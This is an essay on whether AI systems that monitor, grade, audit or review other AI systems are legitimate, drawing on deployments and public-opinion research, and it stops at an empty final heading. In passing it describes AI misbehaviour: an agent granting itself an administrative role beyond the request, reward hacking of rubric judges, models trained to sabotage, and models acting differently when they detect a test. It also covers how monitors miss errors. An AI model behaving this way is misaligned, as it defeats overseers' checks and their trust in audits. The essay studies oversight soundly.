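# Public legitimacy of using AI systems to oversee other AI systems

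## How AI systems check other AI systems, and what would make that legitimate

In AI-on-AI oversight, one AI system monitors, tests, grades or reviews another and can flag, block or change what it does. An overseer is any person, body or AI system that checks another system. Companies use AI overseers to stop AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) from deleting files they should leave alone, to score a model's answers during training, and to probe a finished model before customers get it. Platforms that already use AI to decide cases must also choose whether to use it to handle complaints.

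There is little research on whether the public, regulators and courts accept AI systems as overseers of other AI systems, or on whether they should. These questions are separate from how well the systems do the job, which is partly an engineering question. Most surveys and experiments have asked people about AI systems that make decisions about people or policy, and very few have asked about an AI system that checks another. People's answers about AI decision-makers may suggest what they would think of an AI overseer, but this is an inference.

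### Why developers hand the checking to software

The main reason to have AI systems check other AI systems is the volume of actions to review. If a hypothetical company's agents performed one million actions a day, and a human reviewer needed two minutes to judge each one, reviewing a single day's actions would take about 4,170 eight-hour workdays. If an AI monitor screened the actions first and passed on 1% of them, the reviewers would have 10,000 to judge, which would take about 42 workdays.

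The saving comes from not reading 990,000 of the million actions. Suppose 1,000 of the million were harmful and the monitor flagged 900 of those. Reviewers would find about one harmful action in every eleven of the 10,000 they read, and the other 100 harmful actions would go through unread. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would probably contain no harmful ones, since the expected number is about 0.1. The company would soon know a lot about its monitor's false alarms but very little about its misses, unless it planted harmful actions and counted how many the monitor failed to flag.

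Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, argues for such monitors in general because models have become too fast and complex for manual checking to keep up, and an automated auditor does not tire. Shark also notes that somebody or something has to audit the auditor, and that two models with similar training data may have the same blind spots. This tendency of two systems to fail on the same cases, called correlated error, makes one a weak check on the other however well each performs alone.

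### Four forms in current use

In live monitoring, one system checks another while it works. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large example from Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans from manual mode, in which the user approves actions one by one, to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call (a command or request that the agent sends to another program). The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, but the agent selected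 a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. Anthropic bases the change partly on its own test, in which the classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

AI grading during training concerns a model that may not have reached any customer yet. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. Many questions have no answer key. For these, developers often have a second model, the judge, award the score from a rubric, which is a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), which goes on to propose a method without a judge, sets out the usual formula:

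score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Each w is the weight of one criterion, and each v is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give weight 5 to advising emergency care, 3 to asking about other symptoms and 2 to plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7, and training makes answers like it more likely. The judge's mistakes and gaps in the rubric therefore carry over into the trained model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without answering well, as overfitting to a brittle rubric.

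AI can also write the rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) used AI-generated rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on 1,204 prompts from the medical dataset HealthBench. It used expert-written rubrics only after training, to score the model's answers to 500 other prompts.

Before release, developers run automated audits. Petri, an open-source audit tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses two models besides the one under test. An auditor model simulates scenarios in which the target might deceive, flatter or help with a harmful request, and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Audit results go into the documents that accompany a release. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model had slipped slightly on overall misaligned behaviour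 in the automated audit. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test that AISI built on top of Petri, which simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.

AISI wanted that realism because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In a LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures on this. In 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it took the situation for a test and let that shape a substantive choice. For three other recent Claude models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, outsiders cannot tell how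 much to discount a good audit result. The 43% figure also came from a judge model's scores, so measuring this weakness in the AI audit relied on AI too.

Members of the public are most likely to encounter AI-on-AI oversight when they contest a decision. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a gradual move to AI-first enforcement of the rules on Facebook and Instagram. By the middle of the year, language models had taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. An AI system that removes a post is judging a person's conduct. AI-on-AI oversight begins only if the person appeals and a second AI system reviews the first system's decision. Meta promises that people will make the final decision when a user appeals the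 disabling of an account. For appeals over a single post, it gives only a general assurance that people handle the most complex and high-stakes decisions, with no explicit promise that a person will decide.

### Who has the last word

The same technology can leave people with nearly all the power or with none. The table shows four arrangements across that range and how much reading time each would require at the hypothetical company with a million actions a day. The third row is based on a sample of one action in a thousand.

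| Arrangement | Actions a person sees each day | Reviewer-days needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises a human overseer, who decides every case | 1,000,000 | about 4,170, less any time the advice saves |
| AI screens, and people see only what it flags | 10,000 | about 42 |
| AI decides, and people sample afterwards | 1,000 | about 4 |
| AI decides alone | 0 | 0 |

Having an AI advise a human overseer suits small numbers of important cases. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit by having a human auditor, assisted by an automated auditing agent, predict which of five models were saboteurs. Three had learned to delete data, make unwanted breaking changes to code or answer unhelpfully during the company's internal work; the other two were harmless. The human auditor was responsible for the prediction, but the agent could easily sway it by choosing what to look at. The saboteurs had not been trained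 to hide, so the exercise tested only whether the audit works in basic cases.

When there are too many cases for people to review, organisations usually have an AI system screen them first. OpenAI, for instance, has an AI monitor that reads its internal coding agents' sessions afterwards and sends suspicious ones to people, as IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported. People make the final decision only on the cases the monitor flags, since the monitor closes the rest by not flagging them. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that "humans make the final decision" on alerts even if an AI system settles 99% of cases.

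When people review a sample of decisions afterwards, they can correct the overseer, but usually too late to change the decisions they review. The training method in *APTER* (2026) is a mild version of this. It uses a judge model's scores as rewards, and human annotations replace or calibrate those scores where developers have them. Without annotations, the AI judge alone decides how to score each answer, as is usual in rubric training.

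Claude Code's auto mode fits no single row, because the AI classifier alone decides when it lets an action through, but the user decides after it blocks several in a row. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight at Oxford, made a related distinction on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. A doctor who checks a recommended treatment before anyone acts on it is "in the loop". Once an AI agent acts on its own recommendations, a person can at best be "on the loop", watching and ready to intervene. Answers to a survey question about "human oversight" will be hard to use unless the question specifies which kind.

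### Legitimacy, trust and effectiveness

Writers on AI use the word "legitimate" in at least three ways. Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard an authority or procedure as rightful, and surveys and experiments can measure it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word in this sense, following the political theorist David Beetham in treating legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri separates this from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Even if a system does everything its designers hoped, people may object that nobody gave the designers the right to set its objectives. Abiri's evidence is social media, where access and distribution improved enormously while the public came to resent a few firms' control over who sees what. This is a fair warning,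 but social media is only an analogy for AI oversight. Few people have seen an AI monitor at work, and the public may care much less about who sets the rules for a coding agent than about who sets the rules for speech.

Normative legitimacy is whether an authority or procedure is in fact justified, whatever people think of it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in government, holds that trade-offs between values need democratic legitimation that technical systems cannot supply, "no matter how capable". The article is otherwise hopeful about AI oversight. It suggests that courts and legislatures could use AI systems to examine the substance of an agency's decision at low cost, and that systems with objectives truly aligned to the public good would need less oversight. These positions are consistent only if a task can be split into a technical part and a part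 that involves values.

Every AI monitor has a threshold for intervening, and lowering it blocks more harmful actions but also interrupts more harmless work. Accuracy figures can describe this trade-off, but they cannot determine how many interruptions are worth accepting to prevent one harm, or whose interruptions count. A firm hardly needs a public vote to monitor its own coding agent, since it bears most of the consequences and can switch the monitor off. The need for authorisation grows as the consequences fall on people who never agreed to the arrangement and cannot opt out.

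Legal validity is the narrower question of whether an arrangement satisfies the law that applies to it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for certain high-risk systems, but an organisation might formally comply without achieving much. In an example Laux gave on the podcast, a manager appoints a colleague as the human overseer, hands over two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, and marks the requirement as met. Only a test of what the colleague does afterwards would show whether the instructions worked.

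All three differ from trust, which is a readiness to rely on someone or something, and from effectiveness, which is the share of errors and harms that an overseer stops. A patient may trust a diagnostic program and still think the hospital was wrong to use it without asking. A citizen may fully accept a court's authority yet expect it to rule badly. Studies of AI often measure trust, fairness and legitimacy with neighbouring questions in one survey, but a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

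### Where legitimacy can come from

Political scientists sort the sources of legitimacy by stage of decision-making. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input and output legitimacy in his work on the European Union, and Vivien Schmidt and others added throughput legitimacy between them. Starke and Lünich apply this scheme to AI in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say, through elections and public debate. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process was open, accountable and consultative. Output legitimacy depends on how good the results are.

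An AI overseer's strongest claim to legitimacy is its output, since it can check more cases, faster and around the clock. Its throughput legitimacy depends on things its operator controls, such as published rules, logs and reasons. For example, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explaining that independence from any AI lab would help others see the tool's results as neutral and credible. Input legitimacy is the hardest to establish because the public rarely had any part in choosing the overseer or its rules, and a better process can't easily make up for that. Abiri argues that the reasoned opinions of the Oversight Board, the court-like body Meta set up to review its content decisions, may justify how Meta moderates speech without justifying why Meta should hold that power at all.

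Research on procedural justice examines how people react to the way decisions are made. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found that disputants value control over how their case is presented, even when someone else decides it. The psychologist Tom Tyler later extended the idea to police, courts and other authorities. He argues that people comply because they regard authorities and procedures as proper, not only because the outcome suits them. Abiri applies this to opaque software, arguing that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they get an explanation they can follow and signs that they were heard and treated neutrally and with respect.

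A user whose account had been disabled complained on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that the appeal "feels like a second automated step rather than meaningful review". This is one person's impression, and the user admitted being unable to verify similar reports from others. Meta's stated policy is that people decide such appeals. But if a person did decide this one, the user saw no sign of it, and perceived legitimacy depends on what people can see.

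Procedural justice applies more to some forms of AI-on-AI oversight than to others. Findings about voice and respect apply directly to appeals, because a complainant wants a hearing. They apply loosely to live monitoring, where blocking a command delays a user and perhaps protects a third party who never learns of the danger. They hardly apply to grading during training, because nobody is waiting for the score and the people it will affect are the model's future users. For grading, it is more useful to ask who wrote the rubric.

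Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, makes a similar argument about language models that moderate online speech. Huang considers accuracy a misleading measure because it lumps easy cases together with hard ones. Easy cases have a right answer and mainly need speed, but reasonable people disagree about the answer in hard cases, so the affected person can fairly ask for reasons and a chance to take part.

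Someone must also answer for mistakes. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question it, pass judgment and impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) turns Bovens's three conditions (information, debate and judgment) into a rating scale. Accountability is strong when all three operate before an independent forum that has shown it can enforce its decisions. It is strained when the information depends on self-reporting, and it fails when there is no competent forum or no consequences. A company's audit of its own model, published in its own release document, would rate as strained, however good the auditor model was.

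The scheme also partly eases Shark's worry about who audits the auditor. A third AI system above the second may catch more errors, but it cannot fine anyone or withdraw a licence, so adding models to the chain never supplies an account holder. An AI overseer can produce an explanation, but it has no money, office or reputation to lose, so the account giver has to be the company or agency that deployed it. The problem comes when that company blames an employee instead. Laux recalled Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person near the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

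### Two test cases

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to prepare decisions on housing benefit. The software vendor adds a second AI system that checks each decision and blocks those it classifies as mistaken. Its checks are right 99 times in 100. The vendor doesn't tell the council or the claimants about the second system.

This monitor is effective, and its output legitimacy is good. It has no input legitimacy and little throughput legitimacy, because a claimant whose payment it wrongly stops gets no reason and does not know whom to ask. Residents have not heard of the monitor, so they cannot yet trust it or see it as legitimate, and only research could show what they would think of it. Its legal validity depends on the contract and on benefits law, and its 99% accuracy may be irrelevant to both. The vendor could reply that claimants are better off with fewer mistakes and that a council vote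 would have been a formality. That reply has some force for arithmetic errors, but less for claims that require judgment, where the vendor privately decided how many wrongful refusals the city should tolerate to avoid one wrongful payment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reserves its lowest legitimacy rating, "failing", for arrangements that exercise quasi-governmental authority without any democratic authorisation, and this monitor comes close to that description.

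Now suppose the council replaces the monitor with a human reviewer appointed by public vote. The reviewer is well liked, meets claimants, listens patiently and signs every file, but never catches an error. Perceived legitimacy and trust are both high. Laux observed on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. The appointment may well satisfy a statute that requires only review by a person, but its normative legitimacy is weaker than it looks. Although the council authorised the post, the review does not improve the results, and claimants have no real say because their hearings never change anything.

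City residents would very likely rank the reviewer above the monitor in a survey, even though the monitor led to more corrected errors. People who think results justify an overseer will want the monitor back, with a council vote and a way to appeal added, while those who think people should answer to people will want a better reviewer. The cases cannot settle that disagreement, but they do show that an overseer's popularity is not evidence that it protects people, and that its accuracy is not evidence that it has a right to decide.

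### How experiments measure acceptance

In a vignette experiment, respondents judge short scenarios whose details vary at random. Starke and Lünich ran one with 572 people on how the EU should distribute its annual budget. In the scenario, politicians decided, an AI-based system decided, or politicians chose among the system's suggestions. Because each respondent was randomly assigned a version, the groups were alike on average, and differences in their ratings could be attributed to the change in the text. Respondents rated the existing human procedure highest on input legitimacy. They rated it no differently from the mixed procedure on throughput and output legitimacy, and they tended to see the AI system on its own as illegitimate. The study tested an AI decision-maker with power over public money, not an AI system that checks another. In any vignette experiment, a respondent who reads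 "an AI system decides" may also assume unstated details, such as cost-cutting, and react to those.

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents choose between two options with randomly assigned features, and usually repeat the task with new pairs. Researchers might describe the oversight of a hospital's AI agent by who checks the agent (an AI system or a person), who tests the checker (the vendor or an independent body) and whether patients can appeal. They usually report the average marginal component effect, which is how much changing one feature changes the probability that respondents choose an option, averaged over the combinations of the other features. If respondents in this hypothetical study chose 56% of the options with an independent tester and 44% of those with the vendor as tester, the effect of independent testing would be 12 percentage points.

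The 12-point effect does not mean that 56% of the public approve of the arrangement, because a respondent who dislikes both options still has to pick one. The effect also depends on the baseline, and might be far larger if independent testing were compared with no testing at all. Finally, the effect is an average, so it would still be 12 points if independent testing added 24 points when an AI system does the checking and nothing when a person does, with equal numbers of each. To show what would make an AI overseer acceptable, researchers have to report the effect separately for AI and human checkers.

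## How people rate an AI reviewer against a human one

The studies closest to AI-on-AI oversight are about appeals. Researchers ask whether a person or another algorithm should review an algorithm's decision that hurts someone. Henrietta Lyons and colleagues at the University of Melbourne have done much of this work. Their findings apply directly to AI review of appeals, since an algorithm that reviews another algorithm's decision is an AI overseer, but much less to live monitoring or to grading during training.

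### Appeals against an algorithm

In 2022 Lyons and colleagues published a conjoint experiment on ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. The reviews differed in who did them, how they worked and how long they took. Respondents preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result.

Respondents' preference for a human reviewer can hold even if, as some later readers of the study have concluded, the type and speed of the review mattered more than whether the reviewer was human. Suppose that, in a similar study, replacing an algorithm with a human reviewer made respondents 15 percentage points more likely to choose a process, and cutting the wait from six months to one day made them 30 points more likely. Speed would matter more, but respondents would still tend to pick the human if both reviews were equally fast. The ranking also depends on which waiting times the researchers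 chose. If the slow review had taken two days instead of six months, speed might have added only 2 points, less than the 15 from having a human reviewer. The preference for a human is therefore the more robust finding, and the ranking may not hold for appeals with other waiting times.

A platform with millions of appeals needs to know how long people would wait for a human reviewer. With the invented figures above, many respondents would take an algorithm's answer tomorrow over a person's answer in six months. They could make that choice and still care who reviews them.

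Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer human reviewers because humans look easier to influence than algorithms. On this account, people want control over the process because it improves their chances of a good outcome. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also more strongly preferred human review. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure they were understood. The link with desire for control is a correlation, since researchers can't assign a personality trait at random, but it fits Thibaut and Walker's findings about disputants in the 1970s.

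People may prefer a human reviewer because they want to be understood or because they want to influence the reviewer, and these are very different reasons. Suppose a tenant loses housing benefit because the system counted a one-off insurance payment as income. A reviewer who can recognize that the payment was one-off makes the result more accurate. But a reviewer who gives way to whoever argues best will also reverse correct decisions, more often for confident and articulate people. To the extent that people choose a human because they expect to persuade the reviewer, their choice reflects their own chances of winning and is weak evidence that they think algorithmic review is wrong.

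The technology has also changed since 2022, when respondents who read that an algorithm would review their case may well have pictured the same calculation running a second time. A language model can now ask a tenant what a payment was for and read an insurer's letter. If people mainly want a reviewer to understand them, such a reviewer might close part of the gap with a human. If they mainly want influence over the decision, it would close the gap only by being easy to persuade, which would make it a poor check. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the features people associate with a human reviewer one at a time. A 2025 study by Lyons, Miller and Velloso took a step toward this by varying the reviewer's independence, communication, style and cost, as well as whether the reviewer was a person.

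Some of the demand for human review may also be habit. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, analysed public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Submitters mostly thought about contesting an algorithm's decision as they would a person's, and they asked for human review. Few considered whether procedures built to catch human errors would suit algorithmic ones, and only a few mentioned that human reviewers have their own biases, take longer, cost more and can't keep up with large numbers of cases. The paper leaves open whether submitters were right to favour existing procedures, which may be the best available. It also raises the question of whether a human reviewer could rely on the information that went into the algorithm's decision. If people who took the trouble to write to a government rarely weighed these limits, survey respondents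 with a minute to answer probably don't either.

Research on decision-makers has produced similar findings. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that most studies comparing a human decision-maker with a fully automated one found that people considered the human fairer. Proposed explanations include people's beliefs that humans are easier to convince and can consider factors that can't be quantified. Both explanations would also apply to reviewers. People may also feel a greater need for review when software decides. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a RAND survey, found respondents slightly more likely to turn to legal processes over a problematic decision by an algorithm than over one by a human. But studies seldom offer an AI reviewer as an option.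 For example, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested an appeal to a person after an AI rejection, but not an appeal to another AI.

### What people think once they have read the reviews

Most of these respondents had to imagine the reviewer, but academic peer review offers a rare case in which people rated an AI reviewer after reading its work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where submitted papers received both AI and human reviews. The organisers surveyed authors and all three levels of the reviewing committee. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human reviews on six of nine measures of review quality.

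Here, AI reviewed people's work rather than other AI systems, and the raters were AI researchers, who know the technology far better than most of the public. They also rated the quality of a text, and an author might find the AI's comments more thorough but still object strongly to an AI rejecting the paper. The result is consistent with the preference for human review in appeals, where the reviewer has power over the outcome and the respondent imagines having something to lose.

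The reviewers' comments on errors matter more for AI-on-AI oversight. Reviewers reported that the AI raised points a human would have struggled to catch, but missed points a human would probably have caught. A human and an AI that miss different things work better together than either does alone. That benefit would shrink if an AI reviewer tended to make the same errors as the AI system it was checking. Respondents who prefer a human reviewer could therefore be right, though few of them would give this reason.

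### Who should answer for an AI system

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, studied who should answer for an AI-assisted decision (the account giver, in Bovens's scheme) and to whom (the account holder). They asked 978 people in China to imagine they were about to receive a welfare subsidy. In the scenario, an AI system called "Welfare Calculation" works out the amount, staff at the Social Security Bureau confirm it, and a supervisory group oversees the process. The account giver was the AI system, its developers or the officials who operate it, and the account holder was a supervisory group of political leaders, experts or citizens. Each respondent judged three of the nine combinations.

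After each case, respondents rated fairness, acceptance and trust on seven-point scales, and the researchers treated the three together as a measure of perceived legitimacy. The order was the same on all three scales. Respondents rated the operators highest and the AI system lowest as account givers, and citizens highest and experts lowest as account holders.

The differences were small. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare effects across scales. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen rating from the higher group is above one from the lower group is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A chance of 50% would mean no difference. The table applies this formula to the results for trust.

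| Comparison, higher-rated side first | Cohen's *d* | Chance that the first beats the second |
|---|---|---|
| Account giver: people over the AI system | 0.028 | 51% |
| Account giver: operators over developers | 0.146 | 54% |
| Account holder: citizens over political leaders | 0.087 | 52% |
| Account holder: citizens over experts | 0.134 | 54% |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the first was close to zero. On fairness, the developers did not score significantly higher than the AI system. Respondents cared more about which people were responsible for the decision than about whether a person was responsible at all.

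In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AI system was only ever an account giver, answering for a decision, and the supervisory group always consisted of people. Their abstract says that people are more legitimate "account holders" than AI systems, but the experiment did not test AI systems in that role. The results therefore cannot show how respondents would have rated a supervisory group that relied on a second AI system, or whether that group would have done worse than the experts.

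The low rating for experts matters for oversight because AI audits depend heavily on them. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite result. They suspect that it reflects local conditions, since Chinese experts often have ties to the government and citizens may therefore expect them to put efficiency first. The sample may also have affected the ratings. Respondents were about 30 years old on average, had passed a screening question about understanding AI, and reported high trust in both AI and the government, so they probably judge an AI account giver more leniently than the general public would.

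The attention check asked recruits to identify the account giver and the account holder in the story they had just read, and 578 of the 1,672, about a third, failed it. Some were surely rushing to get paid. Still, if that many people cannot say who answers to whom in a short story written to make it clear, respondents to a survey that mentions "accountable AI oversight" in passing will understand the phrase in many different ways.

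Wang and colleagues regard their small effects as a lower bound, because nothing went wrong in their story and people demand accountability most strongly after a failure. Their experiment could not test this, but another Chinese study, *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026), gives it some support. Across three survey experiments with 1,135 participants, it found that accountability mattered most to perceived legitimacy when an AI decision brought citizens a loss. When the outcome was good for them, the system's effectiveness played a greater role.

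These experiments also concerned AI decision-makers. If the pattern holds for overseers, people might judge the same AI reviewer by different standards depending on its task. Claimants would mostly care whether it worked if a benefits office used it to find people who had been underpaid. If the office used it to handle appeals, nearly everyone involved would already have lost something and would want to know who was responsible. Good accuracy figures would then do less to persuade people to accept the reviewer in appeals.

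### What shifts the comparison

Ratings of AI and human decision-makers also depend on what respondents have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered experiment (one planned on record before data collection) with more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Respondents estimated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI made the decision and if human recruiters did. The researchers randomised which question came first.

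People were more worried about discrimination by human recruiters if they had first thought about AI, and less worried about discrimination by AI if they had first thought about human recruiters. Each order thus makes AI look better relative to humans than a comparison of first answers would. As an invented example, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, people asked about recruiters first rate that worry at 40, and people asked about AI first rate that worry at 50, a gap of 10 in the recruiters' favour. If thinking about AI first raises worry about recruiters to 45, the gap within that group is only 5. The gap is also 5 within the other group if thinking about recruiters first lowers worry about AI to 45.

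Researchers may find a larger preference for human reviewers when they ask one group about an AI reviewer and another about a human than when they ask everyone about both. An experiment by Nagtegaal, which Yurrita and colleagues describe, is consistent with this. For complex tasks, people preferred a human working with an AI system to a human alone only when they saw both options. Which method is more useful depends on the situation. Someone whose appeal an AI reviewer rejects has usually not just been thinking about how human reviewers fail, so asking separate groups may better capture that person's first reaction. A city council choosing between AI and human reviewers must compare them, and the side-by-side answers are a better guide to what its residents would say after a debate.

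Discrimination is only one basis for judging a decision-maker, and perhaps the one on which human recruiters are most open to criticism. The same comparison might improve people's views of AI less if it concerned compassion or the ability to explain a decision. Florian Stoeckel, who worked on the study, claims only that comparison could make people more open to AI in some settings, not that it makes them prefer AI in general.

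People can least easily avoid comparing two evaluators when the two disagree, which is also when a reviewer matters most. In *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, Yamamoto and Suzuki looked for a case on which people had no firm view, so that respondents would not simply side with the evaluator who agreed with them. They chose an employee who refuses to help a colleague with a reputation for selfishness, a refusal that most people rate as neither good nor bad.

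In the first experiment, participants saw one manager, human or AI, judge the refusal as good or bad. They accepted negative judgments somewhat less readily, but whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference. In the second experiment, participants saw two evaluators reach opposite verdicts. The pairs were a human and an AI, two humans, or two AIs. Participants favoured the AI over the human only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They did not favour the human when the verdicts were reversed.

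A general liking for AI would have shown up in both mixed pairs, and a general liking for lenient judges would have shown up in every pair. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, the researchers' own account of the work, suggests that people read motives into a human's verdict that they do not read into an AI's. On this view, a human who approves of the refusal seems to endorse retaliation, while an AI seems only to apply a rule. The paper presents this explanation as tentative because the experiments did not measure inferred motives. Participants might instead have had slight preferences for leniency and for AI, each too small to detect alone. The two would add up when the AI was the lenient judge and cancel out when the human was.

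The pairs of two AIs are the most relevant to AI-on-AI oversight, because an AI reviewer that overturns an AI decision also leaves people with two conflicting AI decisions. Participants showed no clear preference between the two. But neither AI had authority over the other, and participants had nothing at stake, whereas an appellant would probably prefer whichever system decided in their favor. If the result for mixed pairs carries over to appeals, an AI reviewer would be most popular when it overturned a harsh decision by a person, for reasons unrelated to whether the reversal was correct.

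People's choice between an algorithm and a human also depends on how the two are described. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments, with 841 participants, on choosing between them for financial and romantic decisions. Schaap, one of the researchers, told AIhub that earlier studies often biased the choice through their descriptions, for instance by comparing a doctor with human empathy to a robot that was good at calculation. When the team described humans and computer systems in the same terms, people chose whichever gave better results or more control. An older survey, reported in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, similarly found that people's choices depended on factors such as price, accuracy, speed and how much was at stake, in situations ranging from a coffee-shop gift certificate to a traffic fine.

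Schaap expects preferences to shift towards algorithms as algorithms improve. That seems likely for someone choosing a financial adviser, but it is less clear for overseers, because the person whose case is under review rarely picks the reviewer and can't easily tell how good it is. In an experiment, the researchers tell respondents which option performs better. An operator may not know how many errors its own monitor misses, in which case it can't give the public a comparable figure. People in these experiments also valued control, which agrees with what Lyons and colleagues found about appeals. Compared with a human reviewer, people might rate an AI that let claimants correct the record and ask for a second look more favourably than one that was only more accurate.

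### What polls on "human control" leave open

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation.

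A year earlier, Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reported that 85% of 1,509 US adults were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". That total combines the 27% who were somewhat concerned, the 27% who were very concerned and the 31% who were extremely concerned, so about 58% chose one of the two strongest answers. The only answer that counted as unconcerned was "not at all concerned", which 10% chose. A scale with a milder option such as "slightly concerned" might have produced a different total.

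No published poll seems to have asked people what they think of AI systems checking other AI systems. The figures on human control don't show that the public would reject AI monitors, because a monitor may be a means of keeping AI under human control. At the hypothetical company whose agents take a million actions a day, most actions would go unchecked without one. A respondent who cares a great deal about human control might want the monitor for that reason, provided that people set its rules, see its alerts and can switch it off. Another respondent who gives the pollster the same answer might think that human control should rule out having one AI system watch another.

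Some respondents may not have been thinking of day-to-day oversight. A truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humanity. To steer people away from such associations, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, told participants before the main questions that "AI" meant systems in use today and their obvious further developments, not Skynet, the hostile system in the *Terminator* films. Participants then said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make particular decisions, and which way of making each decision would be best. These answers are easier to apply to a benefits office than a general wish for human control is, though they still concern an AI system that makes decisions rather than one that reviews them.

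Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* comes nearer to the question because it separates assisting from deciding. It surveyed 5,154 US adults online in July 2026. Fewer than 1 in 10 would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would not use AI at all. But 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, though the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. The large gap between assisting and deciding is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

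If people think about reviewers as they think about decision-makers, most would object to an AI system that closed appeals by itself, and more would tolerate one that flagged possible errors for a human reviewer. Screening falls between the two. A screening system sounds like an assistant, but it settles every case it does not flag. Respondents who accept AI assistance might change their minds if a pollster told them this.

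Respondents who would ban AI from parole decisions might still accept a program that searches past decisions for signs of bias. The Rutgers questions did not separate views on these two uses, and respondents may not have formed any. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they were right 48% of the time on average, about what guessing would produce, and daily users averaged 49%. A pollster asking about AI monitors would first have to explain what they do, and the answers could differ greatly depending on whether the explanation mentioned that they check actions nobody would otherwise check or only that one machine watches another.

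## What human involvement adds to acceptance and to results

In the Rutgers survey, more people would let AI assist with hiring or parole decisions than would let it make them alone. Organisations that automate decisions usually offer a similar compromise, in which software does most of the work and a person oversees it. That person can make the arrangement more acceptable to those it affects and can also improve its results. Researchers have mostly measured these two effects in separate studies, and an overseer who achieves one may not achieve the other.

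In nearly all of these studies, a person oversees an AI system that makes decisions about people or policy. The studies relate only indirectly to AI oversight of AI, in that they show what an organisation might gain or lose by replacing that person with a second AI system.

### What a named overseer is worth

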